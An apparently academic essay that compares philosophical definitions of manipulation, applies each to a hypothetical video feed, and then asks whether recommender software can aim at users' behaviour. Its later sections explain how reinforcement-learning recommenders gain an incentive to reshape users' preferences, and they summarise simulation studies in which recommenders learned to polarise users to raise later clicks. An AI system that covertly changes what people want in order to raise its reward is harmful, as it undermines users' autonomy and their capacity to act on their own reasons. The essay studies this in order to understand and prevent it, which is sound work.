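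The philosopher Moti Gorin gives a nastier example. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, openly hoping that a relapse will cost her the promotion. After a stressful event, Wilson relapses and misses days at work, and Adams gets the promotion. Klenk uses both cases in *(Online) manipulation* and thinks Adams clearly manipulates Wilson.

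Klenk also describes Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, and she does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plans. Her case is the closest of the three to Ruth's. It is also the least clear, because some people will say that the advertisers pestered and influenced her without manipulating her, so Adams is the better counterexample.

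Susser and colleagues anticipated such cases. They suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, since parents rarely admit to using them, but it can't be true of Adams, who doesn't try to hide anything.

Other writers hold that manipulators hide their intentions even when their influence is visible. Radim Belohrad argues that they always project intentions that differ from their real ones, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that they use methods that let them deny what they intend. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager wants, and it is not obvious that the nagging would work better if the teenager could deny it. So some manipulation needs no secrecy, unless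 nagging, peer pressure and what Adams did don't count as manipulation.

### When the target sees through it

Klenk has a further objection that does not rely on intuitions about overt cases. A car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by slyly appealing to a buyer's pride, asking him to imagine what his colleagues will think. The buyer notices the tactic. If manipulation has to be hidden, the salesman has not manipulated anyone, simply because the buyer was alert. Klenk argues that whether an action is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does, not on how the target reacts. Requiring manipulation to be hidden would also make it depend on luck, since the salesman's tactic would no longer count if the buyer happened to overhear him boasting about it.

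He draws two more consequences. The first is that if targets can prevent manipulation by detecting it, they may be obliged to, which would make people who fall for a trick partly at fault. The second is that governments would be tempted to educate the public when they ought to restrain the manipulators. These points are weaker than the objection they are meant to support. A householder who leaves the door unlocked may be imprudent, but the burglar is just as guilty, and a government can prosecute burglars while advising people to buy locks.

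The point about the target's reaction is more serious, but it depends on treating attempted and successful manipulation as the same thing, and Klenk distinguishes them elsewhere. Defenders of hidden influence can reply that whether manipulation succeeds depends partly on the target, just as whether a teacher has taught someone French depends partly on the pupil. They can add that attempted concealment is enough to make an action manipulative. On this view, the salesman acted manipulatively because he tried to hide his tactic, even though the buyer caught him.

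Klenk sets this reply aside, partly because he reads Susser and colleagues as rejecting it. He relies on their remark that, strictly speaking, manipulators have succeeded only when the target is unaware of their scheming. But that remark is about success, and just before it they write that "it is the attempted covertness that is central to manipulation". They are also willing to call people manipulative for frequently trying. Klenk also thinks the reply weakens a common reason for accepting the view, which is that the growth of hidden influence online seems to be a sign of manipulation. It weakens that reason only slightly, because a rise in successful concealment is still some evidence of a rise in attempts.

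The objection from the alert target therefore fails against the best form of the view, though Adams is still a counterexample to that form too. With the amendment, the question about Ruth's feed becomes whether the company was trying to hide its method from her. A company that publishes its ranking rule in plain words does not seem to be hiding it, unless it wrote the page counting on nobody to read it.

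Secrecy can make manipulation worse even if manipulation doesn't require it. Jongepier and Klenk call opacity an "aggravating factor", meaning a feature that makes manipulation more effective, more harmful or harder to avoid. They say the same of personalisation. Their account keeps much of what is plausible in the worry about hidden online influence without making concealment part of the definition.

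### Where coercion begins

If manipulation can happen in the open, something other than secrecy has to distinguish it from coercion. Secrecy could distinguish them because coercion, as Sunstein observes, typically depends on transparency. A robber's threat, for example, works only if the victim understands it. Klenk presents the remaining problem as a dilemma. Either Janice goes along with Mike willingly, and it is hard to say what was wrong with his influence, or she does not, and he seems to have coerced her. In both cases, "manipulation" does not describe a distinct kind of influence.

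The philosopher Joseph Raz proposes a definition between the two. He writes that coercion interferes with people's options, whereas manipulation perverts the way they reach decisions. Janice can still fly to New York and Wilson can still refuse the drink, but Mike and Adams have interfered with how they decide. This distinguishes both cases from coercion without appealing to secrecy. The definition works less well for emotional blackmail. If Mike threatens never to speak to Janice again, she can no longer both take the trip and stay in contact with her father, so he has changed her options, yet most people would still call that manipulation.

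Some philosophers accept that there is no sharp boundary. Joel Feinberg places manipulation on a spectrum of force from outright compulsion to simple requests. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who agrees to take a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The patient isn't convinced that he needs the drug, and he could say no, but it would be awkward. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver hold that pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist. This test is usable, though vague, and it doesn't cover manipulation without pressure, such as the invented visit from a mother.

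Klenk once avoided the problem by allowing manipulation to include coercion. Jongepier and Klenk suggest instead that coercers, unlike manipulators, have to care about reasons, because threats work only on people who can appreciate a reason to comply. This separates the two clearly in principle, but it wrongly implies that Mike isn't manipulating Janice if he threatens to break off contact and wants her to weigh that threat carefully.

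Ruth's feed takes away none of her options and does not penalize her for closing the app, so it neither coerces her nor manipulates her by pressure, wherever the boundary between the two falls. A feed that cancelled a reward she had built up over weeks if she missed a day would put pressure on her.

### Falling short of ideals

Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that to act manipulatively is to try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. The standard is the influencer's own, so he acts manipulatively if he tries to instil a belief he regards as false or an emotion he regards as inappropriate. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*,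 calls Noggle's account the most significant effort to clarify the concept.

Iago is the definition's best case, since he gives Othello both a false belief and unwarranted jealousy. Mike is a harder case because he believes that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. He is not trying to make her feel anything he thinks inappropriate, so by the 1996 definition he does not manipulate her. Barnhill instead defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in her interest, or probably not in her interest in the present context. If Janice's guilt is excessive and deprives her of a good holiday, Mike may well have manipulated her, whatever he thinks she should feel. Barnhill adds that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard matters.

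Pressure is a problem for both definitions. Suppose a manager makes it clear that he will sulk for a month unless a colleague takes on a tedious job. It may be sensible for her to agree, and none of her beliefs, desires or emotions has to be faulty.

Noggle replies with the theory he now calls the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind or an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the chooser's own better judgement. Wilson fits the theory, since she presumably thinks she should not drink and then does. The manager's colleague fits it only if she gives in against her better judgement. If she calmly decides that peace in the office is worth a dull afternoon, Noggle has to find some other mistake or deny that the manager manipulated her. He acknowledges that it remains to be seen whether his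 claim about pressure will convince people.

Gorin's example of a politician raises the opposite problem, because nobody in it makes a mistake. The politician finds out that voters care about the environment and gives them good arguments for protecting it. The voters accept a true conclusion for good reasons and elect her, but she doesn't care about the environment. Jongepier and Klenk think she seems to manipulate the voters. She does by Klenk's definition if she chose the arguments only because they would win votes, but not by Noggle's. Noggle's verdict is at least as natural, since one can call her a hypocrite and still say that she persuaded the voters.

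Massimo Renzo holds a related view, based on reasons rather than ideals, that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action. Klenk also connects manipulation with reasons, but he requires only that the manipulator not care whether the target falls short. He defends this weaker requirement in *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a post for a Cardiff University blog. Companies can have software test two versions of a web page and keep whichever sells more. A designer who only wanted a good page may end up with one that exploits its visitors. Many people would call that page manipulative, though nobody intended its visitors to make a mistake.

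Ruth's feed probably doesn't manipulate her by Noggle's 1996 definition. A rule that ranks videos by predicted minutes doesn't require her to believe anything false, and the company gains as much from an hour of good documentaries as from an hour of rubbish. By Barnhill's definition, the verdict can change from one video to the next. The documentary served Ruth's interests, but a clip that held her attention far longer than it deserved may have manipulated her. On the Mistake Account, the verdict depends on whether she kept watching because of a mistake, for instance while thinking that she ought to be in bed. She was glad she watched the documentary, but that doesn't settle the question, since a person can enjoy a film and still have been wrong to start it so late.

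### Too little reflection

Many people first think of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal messages are reputed to do. Taken literally, this definition excludes almost everything people call manipulation, because Janice, Wilson and Othello all deliberate. Sunstein's definition is more moderate. In 2016 he called an action manipulative to the extent that it "fails to sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein 2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice.

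One of Sunstein's test cases fits the definition particularly well. A property company encourages prospective tenants to focus on the monthly rent and ignore the very high cost of electricity, water and repairs. The company only has to arrange the information so that tenants do not stop to add up the figures. It need not lie, threaten anyone or even hide the figures.

The objection is that much harmless influence does not engage reflection either. People dress up for a first date to make an impression, although one evening's clothes are poor evidence of what someone is like day to day. Frightening pictures of diseased lungs can discourage smokers without giving them new information, and the pictures are not obviously manipulative. Klenk adds that people often have good reasons for thoughts and feelings they have not reflected on, so producing such feelings is not a fault in an influence.

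Sunstein can point to the word "sufficiently". A shout of "Look out!" engages very little deliberation, but as much as the situation allows. Klenk replies that this makes the definition depend on an unstated theory of how people ought to influence one another. The dependence is plainer in the 2025 wording, because saying what respects a capacity requires some view of how to treat people who have it. Sunstein partly agrees. He wants to define manipulation before judging when it is wrong, but says his definitions include something like an account of why it is presumptively wrong.

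His first test case is a platform that uses artificial intelligence to build each user a personal feed. Its goal is to maximise engagement, and some users, including many teenagers, seem to become addicted. Ruth's feed has a similar goal and a better record. By the 2016 definition, whether it manipulates her is a matter of degree and depends mostly on how the screen presents her choices. She has room to reflect if the feed shows her six accurate titles and waits, but very little if it starts the next video two seconds after the last one, even with the same ranking and help page.

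### Exploited weaknesses

Wang, who argued that openness about a credit-scoring algorithm can itself be manipulative, defines manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Susser and colleagues include the same idea in their definition but also require secrecy. Without that requirement, Wang's view can classify Adams as a manipulator, because he knows that Wilson is an alcoholic and exploits it.

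The view also explains a common fear about personal data. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 Australian newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenage users felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements. A lender that used such data to offer people expensive loans when they were most desperate would clearly be exploiting a vulnerability.

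It is hard to say what counts as a vulnerability. If it is any feature of a person that makes an influence work, then a teacher exploits a pupil's curiosity, and all successful influence is manipulation. If it is a tendency to decide badly, then Gorin's politician exploits no vulnerability, since she relies on her voters' good sense. A robber also exploits his victim's fear, but that is coercion rather than manipulation. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a *supposed* weakness, one that the manipulator expects will leave the target unable to resist. This excludes the teacher. It also requires the manipulator to suppose things about the target, a requirement that Adams meets more easily than a ranking rule does.

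On this definition, whether Ruth's feed manipulates her depends on the basis for its predictions. If it predicts that she will watch the documentary based on her interest in the sea, it exploits no weakness. It does exploit one if it has learned from her past behaviour that she rarely stops watching after eleven, when she is tired, and saves its most gripping clips for then. Both patterns could produce the same viewing time. The help page is no defence, because knowing that the feed predicts her viewing time doesn't make Ruth less tired.

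### No common core

Each definition so far fits some cases well but not others. A growing number of writers think this is because manipulation is not one thing. Rudinow's story of a malingerer supports them. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but her hospital's rules require her to admit anyone an officer brings in as suicidal. The malingerer seems to have manipulated them both, although he deceived only the officer and used the rules against the psychiatrist.

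The simplest response is an either-or definition, such as "trickery or pressure". Felicia Ackerman went further in 1995 and argued that no feature associated with manipulation, such as deceptiveness or pressure, is either necessary or sufficient for it. Cohen agrees and treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble clear examples to different degrees. He thinks the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism holds the cluster together. The features that make the metaphor apt include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects on the target, and departing from what people would expect in the situation.

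In a post for Cardiff University, Klenk raises three objections to defining manipulation by a list of features. Such a list can give designers conflicting instructions, since being open about a method may get in the way of preventing harm. It also doesn't explain why such different things should all be called manipulation. And if the forms of manipulation have nothing in common, there may be no reason for the same moral response to all of them, which matters if the law is going to punish people for manipulation.

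The last two objections assume that cases of manipulation share a common nature that the lists miss, which Ackerman and Cohen deny. Jongepier and Klenk, who are fairly sympathetic to this answer, borrow a comparison from Sophie Grace Chappell. Geologists study mountains even though no necessary and sufficient conditions settle what counts as one. Barnhill similarly suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the particular feature of an influence that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem.

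By Cohen's list, Ruth's feed is somewhere in the middle. It models her habits to predict what she will do, and it has at least one effect that she doesn't want. But it also publishes its rule and does roughly what people expect of a video app.

This view is also less of a problem for Klenk's argument than it first appears. The first premise requires only that careless influence be sufficient for manipulation, so someone who thinks manipulation comes in several kinds can accept carelessness as one of them, alongside trickery and pressure. Ackerman's version is harder to reconcile with the premise, since she would presumably deny that carelessness is sufficient by itself, as she does for every feature on her list.

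### Verdicts on the feed

The choice of definition also determines what to investigate, and a finding that settles the matter under one definition may be irrelevant under another. Deleting the help page could change the verdict on Ruth's feed if manipulation is defined as hidden influence, but would make no difference under Klenk's definition. If every video were as good as the documentary, Barnhill would have little to object to, while Klenk would still want to know why the company ranks by minutes. The evidence might come from internal documents, the layout of the screen or Ruth's own judgement of her evening.

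| Definition of manipulation | Does the feed manipulate Ruth? | Fact on which the verdict turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Probably not | Whether she could easily discover how the feed influences her, or whether the company tried to prevent it |
| Non-coercive pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | Whether leaving the app costs her anything |
| Attempt to make someone fall short of ideals (Noggle, 1996) | Probably not | Whether anyone is trying to give her beliefs, desires or emotions that they consider faulty |
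| Making someone fall short of ideals, typically against her interest (Barnhill) | For some videos | Whether a video distorts her attention or desires to her cost |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Yes, if a mistake kept her watching | Whether she watched against her own better judgement or because of a faulty state of mind |
| Failing to engage or respect reflection (Sunstein) | To some degree | How much room the screen gives her to think before the next video |
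| Exploiting vulnerabilities (Wang) | Depends on what the feed has learned | Whether its predictions rely on her interests or on weaknesses such as tiredness |
| No common core (Ackerman, Cohen) | Borderline | How many of the typical features it has, and how strongly |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Yes, if it aims at her viewing and no concern for her reasons explains its method | Why the feed or its makers chose to rank by predicted minutes |

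## Whether software can aim at a user's behaviour

On Klenk's account, Ruth's feed manipulates her only if it aims at her viewing. The company that runs the feed could easily have that aim, since its managers can set targets for viewing time and pay bonuses to staff who meet them. But the second premise of the argument is about software agents, and a ranking program can't make plans or explain what it is trying to do.

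Philosophers have responded in four ways to the question of whether software can aim at a user's behaviour. Some hold that the program has something close to an intention, some that its influence has a function, some that manipulation does not require intention, and some that all the aims belong to people. These responses also differ on who is responsible.

### Reading an aim off the objective

Burr and colleagues model an agent's goals as a utility function, so anyone who knows the function knows what the agent is pursuing. Klenk (2020) argued that, if this model is right, a system whose utility depends on the probability of a click intends to maximise clicking. He expected critics to object that software has no real intentions, since some philosophers think an agent must be able to give an account of its intentions. He replied that the software's behaviour at least exhibits "intention-like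 states, such as aims", and that these are enough.

However, it is easy to find a utility function for almost anything. A thermostat behaves as though it preferred 20 degrees to 15 and believed that the boiler would help, but few people would say it is trying to do anything. The model is also an idealisation, and Burr and colleagues remark that one can often model an artificial agent without distinguishing its goals from its beliefs. In such cases, we may learn more from the utility function about how engineers trained the program than about any state inside it.

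A trained program may also learn something other than what its designers rewarded. Suppose they reward a recommender for viewing time, and it learns to favour videos with a face in the opening shot because those held people's attention during training. If viewers tire of faces, the program will keep choosing those videos until new data correct it. It is then unclear whether the program was aiming at viewing time or at faces.

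Klenk acknowledged in a footnote that he was assuming software agents are agents in the relevant sense, and that his reasoning might fail if being manipulative requires real intention. By 2022 he was no longer sure whether software's inability to care about reasons makes it manipulative or means that, like a stone, it can be neither manipulative nor non-manipulative.

Even if the software agent is the manipulator, it may not be something that anyone can blame. Burr and colleagues say their agents count as moral agents under a definition by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, but take no position on the matter. Klenk wants investigators to establish the agents' intentions and, through them, those of their creators, who may be using the agents as their own method of influence. The agent and its creators could then each be manipulating the user.

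### Influence with a function

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives an account of manipulation that does not require software to have anything like an intention. On this account, whether a means of influence is manipulative depends on its function. The function of the "watch next" option on a video site, for example, is to get people to watch another video. If its function is not to reveal reasons, the option is manipulative, whatever anyone intended.

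A function, in this sense, is an effect that explains why something is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Ruth's feed keeps her watching and warms her phone, but it showed her the lighthouse documentary because of how long it was likely to keep her watching, not because it would warm her phone.

This distinguishes directed influence from accidents without mentioning intentions. Klenk applies it to subscriptions that are tiresome to cancel, a design that critics call a "roach motel". The design's function is to lock customers in, even if no person, group or program intended that result. He says something similar about Sean Parker's remark on exploiting human psychology. Parker did describe an intention, but its connection with what Facebook does to a particular user is tenuous, while the function of the design is much clearer.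 Klenk concedes in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) that a recommender "wants" more of people's time only metaphorically, but he thinks the metaphor is apt because of what the system optimises for.

One objection is that many things have functions, including the traits of plants. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, so males try to mate with them and carry away their pollen. The resemblance exists because of its effect on the wasps, and its function isn't to show them reasons. A biologist may call this manipulation, but nobody blames the orchid. If a news feed manipulates people only in the same way, the charge of manipulation is much less serious than it sounds.

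A recommender can also have several functions. Ruth's feed earns money for the company, holds her attention and finds her an answer about pear trees. To explain a recommendation by its function, we have to identify which of these accounts for it. This is fairly easy when the software ranks videos by a single number, but harder when engineers have combined a dozen objectives in one formula.

Klenk distinguishes a system that someone uses manipulatively from one that itself functions manipulatively. A person or company is to blame in the first case, but he admits that there may be nobody to blame in the second. He says this gap in responsibility wouldn't excuse inventors and companies, just as doubts about a soldier's responsibility don't excuse his superiors. But he thinks it more important to ask who has a duty to prevent such influence in future. Klenk had already accepted in 2022 that people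 can be manipulated without a manipulator, though that argument was about injustice and did not attribute aims to technology.

### An algorithm that surprised its engineer

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson remove intention from the definition of manipulation in *Manipulative Machines* (2022), and summarise their view in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people. It measures interest in a video by how long people watch, and interest in an advertisement by clicks. After training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos that call for insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. The second group seems to have been manipulated,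 but the engineer doesn't seem to be the manipulator, because she had no idea this would happen.

Dropping intention from the definition would make it too broad. Suppose a man who has been sober for three months sees a stranger at dinner who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he longs to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him in a way that bypasses his rational decision-making, but has not manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that the influence must exist partly because it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making. The stranger's looks have nothing to do with how the man might react, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

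This resembles Klenk's functional account, since both depend on what explains the influence, but the two can lead to different conclusions about Ruth. For Klenk, the lighthouse documentary is manipulative if the feed did not choose it in order to reveal reasons. For Pepp and colleagues, it also matters whether such recommendations tend to bypass people's judgement, and a good documentary may not do so.

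Bypassing judgement might seem to explain nothing in the Instagram case, because the algorithm responds only to minutes watched, and a minute of horrified staring counts the same as a minute of careful study. The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. Perhaps the algorithm likewise selects videos that bypass judgement, but selects them only for the minutes they bring.

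Pepp and colleagues have a good reply. Being green doesn't help a ball through the hole, but the videos gain viewing time by provoking gut reactions, so those reactions are part of why the algorithm selects them. However, this reply makes their account harder to apply, because an investigator would need to know why people watched, and a record of viewing times doesn't contain that information.

Pepp and colleagues identify the algorithm as the manipulator but place the duty of care on companies, which should take appropriate precautions before releasing such algorithms. A particular engineer's intentions matter much less.

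### The software as a tool

One could say instead that only people and organisations have aims. Calling an algorithm manipulative would then mean that its makers or owners manipulate people with it. *(Online) manipulation* allows for this by distinguishing technologies that firms use as tools from technologies that are themselves agents of manipulation.

Klenk rejects the idea that technology is a mere tool, comparing it to the American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people. Guns make a heated argument more likely to end in death. More generally, technologies have affordances: they make some actions easier or more likely than others. A chair, for example, makes it easier to sit, but it does not aim to make anyone sit. Someone who thinks that only people have aims can therefore accept that tools affect what people do.

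The surprised engineer is a more serious problem for this view, but only the propaganda was unintended. She intended people to watch and left the method to the software. Similarly, the website owner in Klenk's example lets software install whichever page design works best. The owner aimed at an effect on visitors and didn't care how the software achieved it, so the owner can meet both of Klenk's conditions even if the software meets neither.

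The Instagram engineer has a better excuse than the website owner, because she wanted the algorithm to find things that would interest people. That may amount to some concern for their reasons. Her excuse is weaker if she sees the results and leaves the algorithm running.

If only people and firms have aims, the conclusion should be that some firms use software agents to manipulate people. This gives up Klenk's claim about the software itself, but it may be more useful to critics of the platforms, because a company can pay a fine or change its objective.

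It is hard to establish what the company's attitude was. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can identify one. It concludes that manipulation is a flawed analysis of problematic online influence. This is a serious objection to any view that depends on the attitudes of firms, since hundreds of employees may adjust a ranking formula for different reasons. It is less serious for the functional account, which requires only an explanation of why the feed shows what it does.

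The functional account and the tool view are compatible. The functional account explains how a feed's influence can be directed at viewing even though the feed has no mind, and the tool view explains why the company is responsible for that influence. Together they support the "directed" half of the premise, as long as "attempt" doesn't imply that the software tries the way a person does.

### What three learning set-ups select for

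How closely a program's choices depend on their effects is a technical question, and the answer varies with how engineers train the program. In the simplest set-up, a model predicts the next click and a separate rule ranks videos by the prediction. Engineers collect records of what people saw and whether they clicked, and the model learns to estimate the probability *p* of a click. During training, each record produces a penalty, commonly this one:

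L = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not. The penalty is small if the model gave a high probability to what happened. A click does not itself reduce the penalty, so the model does just as well by correctly predicting that nobody will click on one video as by correctly predicting that everyone will click on another. The system favours clicks only because engineers have added a rule that puts the videos with the highest *p* at the top.

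A bandit algorithm learns from the results of its own choices. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of these machines wants to find the one that pays best without losing too much money on the others. A bandit algorithm that recommends videos mostly shows ones that similar people have clicked on, and sometimes tries another. Standard versions treat each choice as a separate problem, so they credit a recommendation with the click that follows immediately but not with clicks next month.

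Bandits are a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Fuller versions also give an action credit for later rewards. The agent tries to maximise a total such as this:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If each step is one session, r₀ is the reward in the present session, r₁ the reward in the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0, only the present session matters, but if it is higher, the agent can increase its total by changing what the user will want later.

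Suppose that each evening Ruth's feed can show her either a gardening video, which she clicks with probability 0.5, or an episode of a true-crime serial. She clicks on the serial with probability 0.3 the first time she sees it, but seeing it, even without clicking, raises the probability to 0.8 from then on. A system that maximises only the first evening's expected clicks will choose gardening. A feed that uses reinforcement learning with γ = 0.9 and no fixed end will choose the serial. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), gardening every evening is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5, while the serial is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8/0.1 = 7.5. The feed would choose the serial for any γ above 0.4.

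A bandit could also end up showing Ruth the serial. If it shows her one episode as an experiment, she acquires a taste for the serial, and the bandit then detects that the serial gets more clicks. But it would not have chosen the first episode for its effect on her taste.

| Set-up | What training rewards | Does it select for a click now? | Does it have an incentive to change what the user wants later? |
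|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction with a ranking rule | Accurate predictions | Yes, because of the ranking rule | Not from ordinary training |
| Bandit algorithm | Immediate clicks | Yes | No, though it may change the user by accident |
| Reinforcement learning over many sessions | Present and later clicks together | Yes, unless a different choice brings more clicks overall | Yes, if the change raises the total |

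On the functional account, all three systems direct their influence at clicks, but they differ in how changes in the user relate to that aim. Such changes are accidental under Klenk's definition if they are only a by-product of pursuing clicks. Under reinforcement learning over many sessions, however, the change in Ruth's taste may be the reason the feed recommended the serial, in which case the change is part of the feed's method.

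An incentive to change what people want is not always bad. A music teacher has her pupils practise dull scales partly because they will enjoy playing more later. Rewarding long-term results can also discourage clickbait, since a viewer who feels cheated may not come back.

### Incentive and intent

An incentive also doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour would increase its reward, or reduce its penalty, during training. It has intent if it acts as if it were pursuing that incentive. This definition of intent requires no claim about whether the system has a mind.

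In the example of the serial, the agent with γ = 0.9 has an incentive to change Ruth's taste. But if it never tried the serial during training, it will not have learned that changing her taste brings extra clicks, and it will not act as if it were pursuing that change. One could test for intent by altering a simulation so that the change no longer brings extra clicks. If the agent retrains in the altered simulation and stops showing the serial, that is evidence that it had been showing the serial to change her taste.

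Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Their definition is narrower than Klenk's because it requires covertness, so a feed with an honest help page might not meet it. They concluded that researchers had no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable ways to measure it. They therefore could not rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without the designers intending it, and recommended precautions.

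### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers have used simulations to test whether learning systems act on such incentives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that are meant to optimise only immediate results. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it will later receive, as when a recommender changes its users. The paper's basic test offers a choice between two actions, one of which always gives a higher immediate reward but reduces the reward at the next step. A system that maximises only immediate reward should choose that action every time.

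Some systems failed the test. In one version, the researchers added an outer training process that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worse performers with copies of the better ones. A learner that sacrificed some immediate reward did better over time, so the outer process could favour it even though its own training ignored the future. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, also sometimes failed when set to ignore later rewards. Both kinds of system passed when the researchers moved learners between environments, so that the learners no longer benefited from the changes they had caused.

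Krueger and colleagues then built a simple simulation in which a content recommender's choices could change users' interests or drive users away. Learners with a strong outer process improved their performance partly by changing the population of users. A model trained only to predict clicks has no incentive of its own to change people, but an outer process that selects among models can supply one. A company that tests versions of its recommender for months and keeps the one with the best long-term engagement might be running such a process, though the experiment did not test a real company's system.

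In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2023) studied a more direct case, which they call "user tampering", where a recommender changes users' opinions as part of a strategy to increase long-term engagement. They simulated a recommender of political content that learned by Q-learning. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because they would then click more reliably on content that matched their new views. They also used causal diagrams to analyse proposed designs for such recommenders, and found that those designs did not adequately prevent tampering. In this simulation, polarisation was a means to later clicks, so it was not an accident in Klenk's sense.

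In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell looked for a way to detect and prevent unwanted changes in users' preferences before a recommender goes into use. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They compared the predicted changes with a standard of "safe" change, such as how preferences would develop without the recommender's influence, and penalised the recommender for departing from it. In their simulations, the model predicted preference changes well, and the penalised recommender avoided manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement. The method depends on a judgement about which changes are safe. If a user would have become bored or prejudiced without the recommender, it is not obvious that the recommender should preserve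 that development.

All three studies used simulated users, and the researchers decided how those users could change. The studies show that a system can learn to exploit its users' changeability. They do not show that real people change as easily, or that the systems on large platforms learn over long enough periods to benefit from changing their users. More recent experiments on chatbots trained on user feedback have also mostly used simulated users.

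The simulations are still relevant to responsibility. The engineer in the Instagram example could say she had no idea what her algorithm would do. A company that now rewards a recommender for engagement over many sessions has less of an excuse, because researchers have warned about this incentive since at least 2020. The company also decides how much weight to give later engagement.

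## Whether maximising engagement excludes concern for reasons

A feed that picks videos to keep Ruth watching directs its influence at her viewing, but the second premise also requires carelessness. The feed is careless if an aim to show users their reasons doesn't explain its choice of methods. Klenk gave two general arguments in 2020 that software is careless. According to the crowding-out argument, aiming to maximise a behaviour displaces the aim of revealing reasons for it. If this displacement is unavoidable, a critic can conclude that a system is careless just from knowing that it maximises engagement. According to the argument from correlations, software cannot aim to reveal reasons because it doesn't grasp what reasons are, which would make all software careless.

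### Leaving a room and staying in it

Klenk asks whether a system can pursue maximum engagement while intending, by the same means, to reveal users' reasons for engaging. He argues that it cannot, because an intention prepares a person to act in one direction. For example, nobody can simultaneously intend to leave a room and to remain in it, since these two directions exclude each other.

That seems right about rooms, but engagement and reasons are not opposed in the same way, as an invented example shows. Omar is learning Portuguese with an app that earns a reward whenever he opens a lesson. Each evening it sends him one of two messages. Message A tells him that tonight's lesson covers renting a flat, which he will have to do in Lisbon next month. Message B warns him that he is about to lose his 40-day streak. (The app manufactured the streak, as Daniel's mother manufactured the chocolate,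 so it doesn't count as a reason here.) Out of every 1,000 learners like Omar, 100 open the lesson after a message like A and 120 after a message like B.

Those 100 learners saw a reason and also did what the app rewards. Someone who sent message A could have intended both results, so the two aims are logically compatible. But the app can't send A and also get the 120 responses that B would have brought. That conflict depends on the response rates, and would disappear if a better-written A reached 13 per cent, because the message that reveals a reason would then also maximise engagement.

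So the two aims are logically compatible. Klenk is inconsistent about how strongly one excludes the other. In his introduction, he writes that the intention to maximise a behaviour "necessarily" crowds out the intention to reveal reasons for it. He later writes only that existing systems that aim for maximum engagement are "unlikely" to intend to reveal reasons.

A better version of the argument doesn't need the comparison with the room. An app that maximises only the response rate always sends the message with the highest predicted rate. If message A is predicted to get 10 per cent and message B 12, it sends B. If A rises to 13 per cent, it switches to A, but only because of the rate, and it will switch back if B reaches 14. A concern for reasons could affect the choice only when the rates are exactly equal, and that would hardly count as concern. Klenk's test depends on what explains the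 choice of method, so this is enough to make the app careless.

However, the improved argument applies to fewer systems, because it covers only those that maximise engagement and nothing else. To use it, a critic has to show that a system has no other objective that could change its choices.

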